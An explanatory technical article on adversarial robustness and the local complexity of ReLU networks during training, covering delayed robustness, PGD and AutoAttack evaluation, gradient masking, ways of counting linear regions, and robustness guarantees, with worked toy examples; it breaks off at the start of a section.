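# Adversarial robustness and the local complexity of neural networks during training

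## Linear regions, adversarial examples and late training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. The ordinary training loss measures mistakes on the training examples but not on nearby inputs, and the resulting networks are usually fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Its accuracy on the evaluation images fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which fits the network to attacked versions of the training examples.

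Some networks seem to become robust without adversarial training if ordinary training goes on long enough. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks after their accuracy on training and test data had leveled off, and attacked them along the way. Accuracy on the attacked inputs started to climb late, in several runs only after about 10,000 training steps, which they called delayed robustness. Over the same period, the learned function became simpler near the data. These networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and the borders between the pieces moved away from the data points and gathered near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. This movement is called region migration. A network's local complexity (LC) is the density of borders near given inputs, though different groups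 define it differently.

Plotting robustness and local complexity against the training step can show whether robustness rises while local complexity falls, but not whether the fall causes the rise, because both may follow from some third change in the weights. Supporting the causal claim requires an experiment that changes one of the two quantities, holds everything else as constant as possible, and measures whether the other changes.

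The claims in the main papers differ in strength. Humayun and colleagues claim that robustness arrives "due to the emergence of a robust input space partition". Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, write only that the late drop in the number of linear regions "corresponds to" an increase in robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a few very large hidden values cause region migration, but in their list of contributions they write that these values "co-occur with" robustness.

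### ReLU networks as piecewise linear functions

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron with one input x, weight w and bias b therefore outputs zero on one side of x = −b/w and wx + b on the other, so its output has a kink at that point.

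Take a network with one input and three hidden neurons:

f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3)

The kinks are at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 3. Between kinks, the slope is the sum of each active neuron's input weight times its output weight. These products are 1, −3 and 2 for the three neurons.

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Slope | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 0 < x < 1 | first | 1 | 1 + x |
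| 1 < x < 3 | first and second | −2 | 4 − 2x |
| x > 3 | all three | 0 | −2 |

Each row is a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The kinks are the neuron boundaries. If the sign of f(x) decides the class, the decision boundary lies at x = 2, inside the third region. A decision boundary need not coincide with a neuron boundary.

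With many inputs, the boundary of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane, the set of inputs x with w·x + b = 0. A deeper neuron's boundary is also flat in the space of that neuron's own inputs, but in the network's input space it bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. Patel and Montúfar call the list of on and off states of all neurons at an input its activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern share one affine function, f(x) = Ax + b, where A is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of the switched-off neurons set to zero. Crossing a single boundary switches one neuron on or off and, except for a negligible set of weight values, changes the slope, so activation regions and linear regions coincide. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU have no exact linear regions, but one can still find where the input to each neuron's activation function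 changes sign, as Humayun and colleagues do for their transformers.

Researchers long focused on counting linear regions over the whole input space as a measure of how flexible a network can be. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that depth lets this count grow exponentially, but typical networks have far fewer regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that at initialization the average number of regions along a straight line grows only linearly with the number of neurons. They also found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks like one over the number of neurons. The distance result matters more for robustness because it describes the surroundings of a particular input. It also means that a larger network starts training with its boundaries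 closer to the data, so raw boundary counts from networks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Suppose a classifier assigns the correct class c to an input x. An adversarial example is another valid input z that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier does not assign to c. The perturbation size ε is meaningful only for a given distance measure and input scale. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, every pixel may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on a digit image of 784 pixels permits an ℓ2 change as large as 2.8. The ε = 8 that Mądry and colleagues used on small color photographs refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, and becomes about 0.031 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

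In the toy network, f(1.5) = 1. With ε = 0.4, the input x = 1.5 has no adversarial example, because f is also positive everywhere between 1.1 and 1.9. With ε = 0.6, the point 2.1 is an adversarial example, because f(2.1) = −0.2.

Nobody can search the whole neighborhood in real networks, so researchers use attacks. The original reports of delayed robustness used the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which works as follows under an ℓ∞ limit.

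1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project back: clip every pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α·sign(∇L(x(t), y))], where y is the true class and Π is the clipping. The attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the final input to the wrong class. Adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly after the attack.

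Measured adversarial accuracy depends a good deal on the attack's settings. Humayun and colleagues mostly used ten steps of 0.0156, which can move a pixel by at most 0.156 from an unperturbed start, short of their largest limit of 0.20. Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under a perfect attack, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. For example, one adversarially trained digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

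PGD can also fail in a worse way. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe gradient masking as the case in which a model lacks useful gradients for finding adversarial examples, although the examples are still there. It can happen without anyone intending it. Compare the toy network with a second one:

g(x) = 1 − 10·ReLU(x − 1.9) + 10·ReLU(x − 2.1)

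The function g equals 1 up to x = 1.9, drops steeply to −1 at x = 2.1, and stays there. Its decision boundary is again at x = 2, so the two networks have the same adversarial examples at every ε. At x = 1.5, however, f has slope −2 and PGD crosses the boundary, while g has slope zero and PGD started at the data point never moves. A random start with ε = 0.6 lands on the slope of g only one time in six. g therefore looks far more robust than f when PGD starts at the data point, although the two are equally robust. The kinks of g lie close to the decision boundary and away from most inputs, as they do after region migration. Trained networks are rarely this flat, so the example does not show that delayed robustness is an illusion, but it does show why the choice of attack matters so much when measuring robustness.

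The loss can also cause masking. Classifiers produce one raw score (a logit) per class, and the usual cross-entropy loss converts these scores to probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when the probability of the correct class is close to 1, the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and limited numerical precision rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. This is especially relevant to late training because a network that already fits its training data can keep lowering the cross-entropy just by scaling up its logits.

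Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. On one published defense for color photographs, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of 49 deterministic defenses, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test, since a model that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack.

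### Grokking, and what "late" means

The idea that a network can change its behavior long after it has fitted its data comes from work on grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before 1,000 optimization steps (updates of the weights). Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to emphasize how late the improvement can come. With larger training sets, the training and test accuracy curves were closer together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced the same delay on images, language and molecules.

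Delayed robustness extends the idea to adversarial inputs. Adversarial accuracy rises late, though test accuracy may have risen early and in the normal way. Humayun and colleagues report this with standard initialization, with and without weight decay.

"Late" in this literature means after training and test accuracy have leveled off. This ranges from about 10,000 steps, where adversarial accuracy starts to rise in the best-known runs, to about 200,000, where it nearly matches ordinary accuracy in one run. The same step count can mean very different numbers of passes through the training data. In one of the main experiments, which uses 1,000 digit images in batches of 200, 10,000 steps are 2,000 passes. With 50,000 photographs in batches of 64, 10,000 steps are only about 13 passes, which few practitioners would call long training, and 200,000 steps are about 256. Fahradyan and colleagues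 find that the change comes relatively earlier in language model pretraining, so "late" fits less well there.

### Why late robustness was a surprise

Earlier theory gave reasons to expect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple classification task in which the trade-off provably exists. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of d further features is extremely noisy, normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

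With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the noisy features falls on the correct side about 99.9% of the time, more often than the single reliable feature. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of every noisy feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. Their theorem covers any classifier for this task. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most δ·p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

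A companion result shows that minimizing the ordinary loss of a standard linear classifier on this task (with slightly larger η) leads to more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% adversarial accuracy. These accuracies hold at the minimum of the loss, so training for longer would not help in this setting. Minimizing the adversarial loss instead gives ordinary and adversarial accuracies of p.

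*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error, which comes from inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie too close to the decision boundary. In these terms, delayed robustness is a late fall in boundary error while ordinary error stays roughly constant. The ordinary loss does not target boundary error directly.

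Mądry and colleagues argued that separating whole neighborhoods of points takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the points alone, and they found that robust training needs larger networks. This seems to conflict with the observation that a network's function becomes simpler as it becomes more robust. Both can be true if the function becomes simpler around the data while complexity collects at the decision boundary, which is what Humayun and colleagues report.

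None of this earlier work rules out robustness emerging late in training. Tsipras and colleagues designed their task so that the most predictive features are also the fragile ones, and a given set of images may only partly have that structure. Humayun and colleagues cite the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as a reason not to take robustness for granted, and they also cite a later proof that the two are compatible when a linear function can separate the classes.

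## How local complexity is measured

Testing whether networks become simpler near the data as they become robust requires measuring how simple the function is there. Counting the linear regions around an image exactly is infeasible because the computation required grows combinatorially with the number of input dimensions. Humayun and colleagues instead count nearby neuron boundaries, using a small set of test points. Patel and Montúfar define local complexity as an average density of boundaries, which they compute from gradients. Both groups call their quantity LC, but the two quantities behave differently in some cases that matter for late training.

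### The sign-change count

The method of Humayun and colleagues works as follows for one input x.

1. Draw P random directions v₁, …, v_P of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and choose a radius r.
2. Place two points on each direction, x + r·v and x − r·v. These 2P points are the corners of a small diamond-shaped neighborhood around x.
3. Pass the corners through the weights and biases of the first layer. Count every neuron whose pre-activation (the value that enters the activation function) is positive at some corners and negative at others.
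4. Apply the activation function, pass the results to the next layer, and count again.
5. Add up the counts over all layers, and average the total over many inputs.

By default, P = 25, r = 0.005, and local complexity is averaged over 1,024 training, test or random points. The method is fast enough to run throughout training. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, 1,000 ImageNet photographs take about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

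In the first layer, step 3 reduces to a simple inequality. A neuron with weights w and bias b has pre-activation w·x + b at the input. At the corners its pre-activation is (w·x + b) ± r·(w·v), so the largest and smallest values lie r·max|w·v| above and below w·x + b. Zero lies between them exactly when

|w·x + b| ≤ r·max|w·v|

where the maximum runs over the P directions. For example, take x = (1, 0) and r = 0.5, with the two axes as directions. The corners are (1.5, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5).

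| Weights w | Bias b | Pre-activations at the corners | \|w·x + b\| | r·max\|w·v\| | Sign change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.8 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.4, 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | no |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.15 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | no |

The distance from x to a boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. All three weight vectors have length 1, so the fourth column gives the distances. The boundary in the last row is 0.45 from x, which is less than r, but it passes just outside the diamond. If one of the directions had been (0.6, 0.8), the right-hand side would have been 0.5 and the method would have counted the neuron.

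This gap becomes much larger in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weight vector. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the largest cosine between w and 25 random directions is typically about 0.08, so with r = 0.005 the method finds first-layer boundaries only within about 0.0004 of the image. Doubling r doubles this distance, but using 200 directions instead of 25 raises the cosine only to about 0.10. Even the smallest ℓ∞ attack limit that Humayun and colleagues used, 0.03, allows a Euclidean change of 0.84, more than 150 times r.

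In deeper layers the method is approximate, because the earlier layers bend the neighborhood and the corners no longer determine its shape. For example, the neighborhood of a one-dimensional input x = 0 might have corners at −1 and 1, and the first layer might have two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If a second-layer neuron adds their outputs and subtracts 0.5, its pre-activation is |x| − 0.5, which is positive at both corners but negative at x = 0. The method misses this neuron, although its boundary crosses the neighborhood at −0.5 and 0.5.

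This method never counts a neuron whose boundary lies entirely outside the neighborhood. Pre-activations are continuous functions of the input, so a neuron whose pre-activation has different signs at two corners must have a boundary somewhere between them. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of neurons whose boundaries cross the neighborhood.

### Checking the count against exact regions

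In *SplineCam* (2023), Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues presented a program that computes a network's regions exactly on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space, usually a plane through three training images. They describe it as the first provably exact method for piecewise linear networks. The boundaries of first-layer neurons cut the slice along straight lines. Inside each resulting polygon the first layer is affine, so the boundaries of second-layer neurons are also straight there and cut the polygon further. The process repeats for each later layer. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

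SplineCam's region counts depend heavily on where the slice lies. For one digit classifier late in training, Humayun and colleagues compared slices of equal area. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two slices away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018.

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the linear regions on planes through images of a zero, a one and a two. They found 12,817 regions for an ordinary classifier with 88.0% accuracy and 4,297 for SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, with 83.5% accuracy. They also recorded the area and elongation of the regions. Much of a plane through three images is not close to any of them, so these measurements describe how a network divides the space between examples of different classes. A network could have few regions there but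 many boundaries right next to each image.

Humayun and colleagues validated the sign-change count in several ways, most relevantly on a network with three layers of 200 neurons, trained for 100,000 steps on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. At 20 checkpoints, they computed both SplineCam's region count and the sign-change count around 500 training images, with a radius of 0.001. Both counts fell, rose and fell again. This supports using the sign-change count to follow changes during training, but not reading it as the number of regions. The two are not proportional in general, since three lines can divide a plane into as few as four regions or as many as seven.

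Another check used a linear network with 50 layers and no biases, so every boundary passes through the origin. The method found all of them at radii from 0.0001 to 10, even with P = 2. This is a weak test, because in such a network the pre-activations at r·v and −r·v are exact opposites, so the sign always changes.

A harder test used an untrained 18-layer network with biases, for which Hanin and Rolnick's work predicts fewer boundaries farther from the origin. The count fell as the neighborhood moved outward, as predicted. Raising P increased the count by smaller and smaller amounts, which fits the slow growth of the largest cosine. Raising r also increased the count, but blurred the differences between locations.

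The radius also matters for deep networks, because the layers can stretch and fold a large neighborhood until its corners are a poor guide to its interior. To measure this deformation, Humayun and colleagues formed a graph by linking every pair of corners except opposite ones. They then tracked the average eccentricity of the corners, where a corner's eccentricity is the length of the shortest path to the corner farthest from it.

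In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the deformation of the neighborhoods grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but stayed low for r ≤ 0.014. ResNet-18 shrank the neighborhoods instead of stretching them, but it also deformed them little below that radius. The default radius of 0.005 is well below this limit. Both networks processed the same kind of image, though, and the limit may not hold for a language model, whose inputs have a different scale. Humayun and colleagues also report that small and large radii gave similar curves over training, so the choice of radius may affect the values more than the trend.

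### A density averaged over noise

At fixed weights, a boundary either crosses the neighborhood or does not, so a tiny change in one bias can change the sign-change count. Patel and Montúfar remove these jumps by averaging over small random changes. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and consider the set B of inputs at which the network's slope jumps. For a ball of radius s around x, their density is

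f(x) = lim (s → 0) E[volume of B inside the ball] / (volume of the ball)

B is made of boundaries, so its volume has one dimension less than the ball's. With one input dimension, f(x) is the expected number of kinks per unit of length. With two, it is the expected length of boundary per unit of area. In this definition, local complexity (LC) is the average of f(x) over the data distribution. The noise is necessary because, without it, a small enough ball around almost any x would contain no boundary, so the density would be zero.

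For a single neuron ReLU(wx − β), the noise replaces β with a random bias b and moves the kink to b/w. The kink falls within s of x when b falls within |w|·s of wx. For small s, the probability of this is 2s·|w|·ρ(wx), where ρ is the probability density of b. Dividing by the interval's length, 2s, gives the density f(x) = |w|·ρ(wx). With σ = 0.05, a value that Patel and Montúfar use, the neuron ReLU(2x − 2) from the toy network has a density of about 16 at its kink (x = 1), about 2.2 at x = 1.05, and practically zero at x = 1.5.

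Their Theorem 2 extends this formula to deep networks:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1{neuron i is good at x} ]

The sum runs over all hidden neurons, and the expectation E over both the data and the noise. Here zᵢ(x) is the pre-activation of neuron i before subtracting its bias. The three factors have separate roles:

- **The gradient norm**, ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖, is the deep-network version of |w|. It converts a range of biases into a distance in the input space. If the pre-activation changes quickly with the input, the noise moves the boundary only a little, so the density is higher close to the boundary and lower farther away.
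- **The bias density**, ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)), measures how likely the noise is to put the boundary exactly at x. It is a normal density centered on the neuron's actual bias, so it is largest when x already lies on the boundary.
- **The last factor** is 1 if the neuron can affect the output at x and 0 otherwise. Patel and Montúfar call a neuron good at x if a path of active neurons leads from it to the output. In a fully connected network, this fails only if every neuron in some later layer is off.

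Neurons that are not good are rare in networks of ordinary width. Patel and Montúfar trained two four-layer networks on MNIST and found none in the wider one at any point in training. They therefore drop the last factor when computing LC, which makes their estimates, if anything, slightly too high. They estimate the rest by computing gradients at data points for several random draws of the noise. In a two-dimensional example, the heat map of these estimates followed the exact regions computed by SplineCam, and also adding noise to the weights made little difference.

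A drawback of this definition is that LC depends on the scale of the weights, even when the function stays the same. The toy network contains the term −1.5·ReLU(2x − 2), which equals −0.75·ReLU(4x − 4). Rewriting it this way changes neither the function nor the position of the kink at x = 1. However, the density at x = 1.05 falls from about 2.2 to about 0.01, and the density at the kink doubles, because the same bias noise now moves the kink only half as far.

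Such rewriting doesn't change the sign-change count, because both sides of its inequality grow by the same factor. Weights can keep growing late in training, so a late fall in Patel and Montúfar's LC could partly reflect larger weights rather than boundaries moving away from the data. Agreement between the two measures is therefore more informative than either measure alone.

### Not all boundaries matter equally

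Crossing a boundary may change the network's slope a great deal or hardly at all. The slope of the toy network changes by 1, −3 and 2 at its three kinks. Replacing the output weight −1.5 by −0.0015 would shrink the middle change to −0.003, making the kink at x = 1 invisible on a plot. The sign-change count would stay the same, and so would Patel and Montúfar's density, because the neuron's own gradient is unchanged and the neuron still has a path to the output. SplineCam would still draw two regions.

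In general, the slope change at a boundary is the norm of the neuron's gradient times the sensitivity of the output to that neuron. Patel and Montúfar's formula includes only the gradient norm, and the sign-change count includes neither factor. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba et al., 2022) raises a related objection. According to Patel and Montúfar's summary, it argues that the exact number of regions may not be the best measure of complexity and proposes a more robust one.

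The objection matters for adversarial examples because an attack succeeds by changing the output. A function stays almost affine across a hundred boundaries if its slope barely changes at each one, but it can go from flat to steep at a single boundary. Low LC also doesn't imply a gentle slope, since one linear region can be arbitrarily steep. Patel and Montúfar prove a bound that connects their LC to the average size of the gradient, but it includes a factor for how strongly the later layers amplify changes.

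| | Sign-change count | SplineCam region count | Patel and Montúfar's LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | neurons whose boundaries separate the corners | linear regions | expected amount of boundary per unit of input volume |
| Location | a small diamond around each input | a two-dimensional slice | the inputs themselves |
| Settings | P and r | position and size of the slice | σ |
| Main omission | boundaries that pass between the corners | everything outside the slice | boundaries far away compared with the noise |
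| Changes if a neuron is rescaled without changing the function | no | no | yes |
| Includes the size of the slope change | no | no | no |

### Networks with smooth activation functions

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope changes gradually from about 0 to about 1, whereas ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1.

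Humayun and colleagues use the sign test on GELU layers. This is a reasonable convention because GELU bends most sharply at zero, but a sign change can come with a much smaller change in slope than it does for ReLU. If a neuron's pre-activation ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 over the neighborhood, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of GELU only rises from 0.492 to 0.508. Both neurons add one to the count, although the GELU neuron is nearly linear there. GELU also bends at pre-activations such as 0.5, but the test doesn't count a neuron whose pre-activation stays positive throughout the neighborhood.

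In language models, x is a point in the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text. SplineCam cannot compute exact regions for GELU networks, so Humayun and colleagues approximated them for a small GPT model. They computed the sign-change count at every point of a 512 × 512 grid on a plane through three embeddings. The count covers only the GELU layers of these models, so it leaves out any nonlinearity from attention and normalization.

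Fahradyan and colleagues justify treating smooth networks as piecewise linear on the grounds that piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This makes linear regions a useful approximation, but it does not specify where their borders lie. Patel and Montúfar define local complexity only for ReLU networks. Their definition, applied literally to a GELU network, would give zero because the network's slope never jumps.

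### Which values can be compared

Values from the two definitions of LC are not comparable, because one is a number of neurons and the other is a density whose units depend on the scale of the input. Sign-change counts are comparable with each other only when they use the same settings. For example, Fahradyan and colleagues use 12 directions, while Humayun and colleagues use 25. With 12 directions, the reach for first-layer boundaries is about 13% shorter on digit images.

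Measurements made with the same P and r are not directly comparable when the inputs differ in size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, about four times as many as a digit image, so the same P and r reach only about half as far. The measurement also depends on which layers are counted. For some convolutional networks, Humayun and colleagues count only the convolutional layers.

Network size can have a larger effect than any of these. With the same P and r, Fahradyan and colleagues report an LC of about 12 for a small GPT model, 48 for a small vision transformer, and 2,483 for Pythia 160M, a 160-million-parameter language model. The models differ in size and in the scale of their embeddings, so these values do not show that Pythia computes a function 200 times as complicated near its data as the small GPT does.

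The safest comparisons follow one network over training with fixed settings, or compare training, test and random points at the same checkpoint. For Patel and Montúfar's measure, a comparison over training also requires checking how much the weights have grown.

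## What low local complexity implies about robustness

When local complexity falls, fewer neuron boundaries lie near the data. Whether this makes a classifier harder to fool also depends on how steep the function is near an input and how close the class scores are to a tie. Inside a single linear region, these quantities can be combined into an exact statement about robustness.

### The safe radius in one region

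Suppose a classifier assigns an input x to class c. The margin over a rival class is the score of c minus the rival's score, and the slope is the gradient of the margin with respect to x. The slope is constant inside a linear region, so moving x a distance t within the region lowers the margin by at most t·‖slope‖. The two scores therefore cannot tie until x has moved at least margin/‖slope‖, provided x stays in the region.

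Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this observation into a guarantee. They use two distances:

- d_B, the distance from x to the nearest edge of its linear region
- d_D, the smallest value of margin/‖slope‖ over all rival classes

The label cannot change within the smaller of d_D and d_B. If d_D is smaller, it is exactly the size of the smallest successful attack, because the tie occurs inside the region. If d_B is smaller, the slope may change at the region's edge, so the true distance to the decision boundary could be barely larger than d_B or many times larger.

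For example, suppose the edge is 0.3 away, the margin is 2 and the slope has norm 10.

| Case | d_B | Margin | Slope norm | d_D | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 (exact) |
| Larger region | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 (exact) |
| Smaller slope | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | at least 0.3 |
| Both changes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 (exact) |

Making the region ten times larger does not improve the guarantee at first, because the decision boundary was already closer than the region's edge. Reducing the slope improves the guarantee, but only as far as the edge. A larger region then improves it further.

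The norm used to measure the slope has to match the attack, so an ℓ2 limit requires the Euclidean norm and an ℓ∞ limit requires the sum of the absolute values. If all 784 entries of the slope are 0.01, the Euclidean norm is 0.28 and the sum is 7.84. With a margin of 2, d_D is then about 7.1 in ℓ2 but only about 0.26 in ℓ∞.

In ordinarily trained networks, the edge is almost always closer than the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues could establish the exact distance to the decision boundary for only two of the 10,000 MNIST test images (0.02%) in each of two fully connected networks, and for none in a convolutional network. Moving the edges away from the data would therefore raise the guarantee for nearly every image, but a better guarantee does not imply that the decision boundary has moved.

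The single-region guarantee can be much smaller than the smallest change that fools the network. For one digit classifier that Croce and colleagues trained to have larger regions, the guarantee averaged 0.22 in ℓ2. Checking up to five neighboring regions raised it to 0.29, and a stronger certification method reached 0.69. Their attack needed an average change of 1.69. The true average is therefore between 0.69 and 1.69, at least three times the single-region guarantee, so a typical attack on this network has to cross several regions.

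Where the formula is exact, it also provides a rare check on attacks. Croce and colleagues found the exact distance for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images for a traffic-sign classifier and compared these distances with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based search for the smallest successful change. The attack's change was at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 images, and 235% larger in the worst case.

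### Why counting boundaries is not enough

The function f(x) = 100(x − 0.5) has no kinks, so its local complexity is zero under every definition and its only linear region is the whole line. Yet shifting the input x = 0.51 by just over 0.01 changes its class. The steepness of f is not the cause, since x − 0.5 has the same decision boundary and is just as easy to fool at that input. We cannot infer where a function's decision boundary lies from its lack of kinks.

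The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. The linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues analyzed is accurate but fragile, and it also has no neuron boundaries.

A function can also have high local complexity and still be robust. One example is a zigzag function that starts at 1 when x = 0 and whose slopes alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, with a kink every 0.01 up to x = 1. With input weights of 1 and σ = 0.05, Patel and Montúfar's density is about 100 in the middle of this interval. The single-region guarantee is at most 0.005, because no region inside the interval is wider than 0.01. But the function is at least 1 throughout the interval and never changes faster than 0.01 per unit, so an attack would have to move the input by at least 100 to change the function's sign.

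If the slope norm never exceeds S, the label cannot change within a distance of margin/S from the input, however many boundaries lie in between. The smallest valid S is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard.

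A third example is closer to what happens in region migration. The function g in the introduction to gradient masking is flat except for a steep drop between 1.9 and 2.1. Now make the drop narrower:

g₂(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 1.99) + 100·ReLU(x − 2.01)

The kinks have moved away from most inputs and toward the decision boundary at x = 2. At x = 1.5, the single-region guarantee rises from 0.4 to 0.49. The true distance to the boundary is still 0.5, so the classifier is as robust as before.

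Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to this kind of rearrangement. Their explanation therefore needs the further step that the decision boundary itself moves away from the data, or equivalently that the margin grows relative to the slopes between the data and the boundary. The theory of Fahradyan and colleagues has the same gap, because it proves that data points end up far from neuron boundaries but not that they end up far from the decision boundary.

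Large regions make the slope at x more informative, because the network keeps that slope over a longer distance. If the region around x is large and the slope is small relative to the margin, the network is provably robust at x. If the slope and margin are the same but the region is tiny, the network's robustness depends on how it behaves in nearby regions.

The sign-change count covers a much smaller neighborhood than the attacks do, so even a count of zero would give almost no information about most of the inputs an attack can reach.

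### From average slope to adversarial examples

Patel and Montúfar try to supply the missing step with the total variation (TV), the norm of the network's input gradient averaged over the data. They show that a low TV can rule out adversarial examples (Proposition 6) and connect TV to local complexity (Theorem 7).

Proposition 6 concerns a network N with one input and one output, which classifies by the sign of N(x). Suppose that N(x̄) is greater than some γ > 0 and that the interval from x̄ − ε to x̄ + ε lies within the range of the data. Let p₀ be the lowest value of the data density on this interval. If

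TV ≤ p₀·γ

then the interval contains no adversarial examples.

The proof is by contradiction. If an adversarial example exists, the output there is negative, so N must fall by more than γ between x̄ and that point. The integral of |N′| over this interval is therefore greater than γ. The data density is at least p₀ throughout the interval, so the interval alone contributes more than p₀·γ to TV, which contradicts the condition.

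The condition is much stricter than it looks. If the data are uniform on an interval, it can hold only when the classifier assigns the whole interval to one class, because a single change of sign makes TV too large. With two classes, the function must change mostly where data are rare.

Suppose the data have density 0.495 on [0, 1] and on [2, 3], and density 0.01 in the gap between them. Let N equal 1 on the first cluster, fall linearly to −1 across the gap, and equal −1 on the second cluster. Its slope in the gap is −2, so TV is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. For x̄ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.495 × 0.9, or about 0.45. TV is below this limit, so the proposition guarantees that no adversarial example lies within 0.5 of x̄.

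The straight line 1 − 2x/3 has the same decision boundary as N, at x = 1.5, so the classifier it gives is just as robust. But its TV is about 0.67, and the condition fails. The line has a much higher TV than N even though it has no kinks in the data range and N has two.

The proof does not extend to several input dimensions. On a line, an attack has to cross an interval that contains some share of the data, but in a plane it can follow a path that has no area. Suppose the data are uniform on a unit square and N equals 1 everywhere except in a small round dent of radius s, where it falls to −1 at the center. The slope in the dent is 2/s and its area is πs², so it contributes only 2πs to TV, or about 0.006 when s = 0.001. TV is then close to zero, but every input near the dent has an adversarial example inside the dent. A ReLU network can approximate such a dent as closely as desired, and with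 hundreds of input dimensions its contribution to TV shrinks far faster as s decreases. Because TV is an average over the data, it can easily miss the rare inputs that an attacker looks for.

### How local complexity limits the average slope

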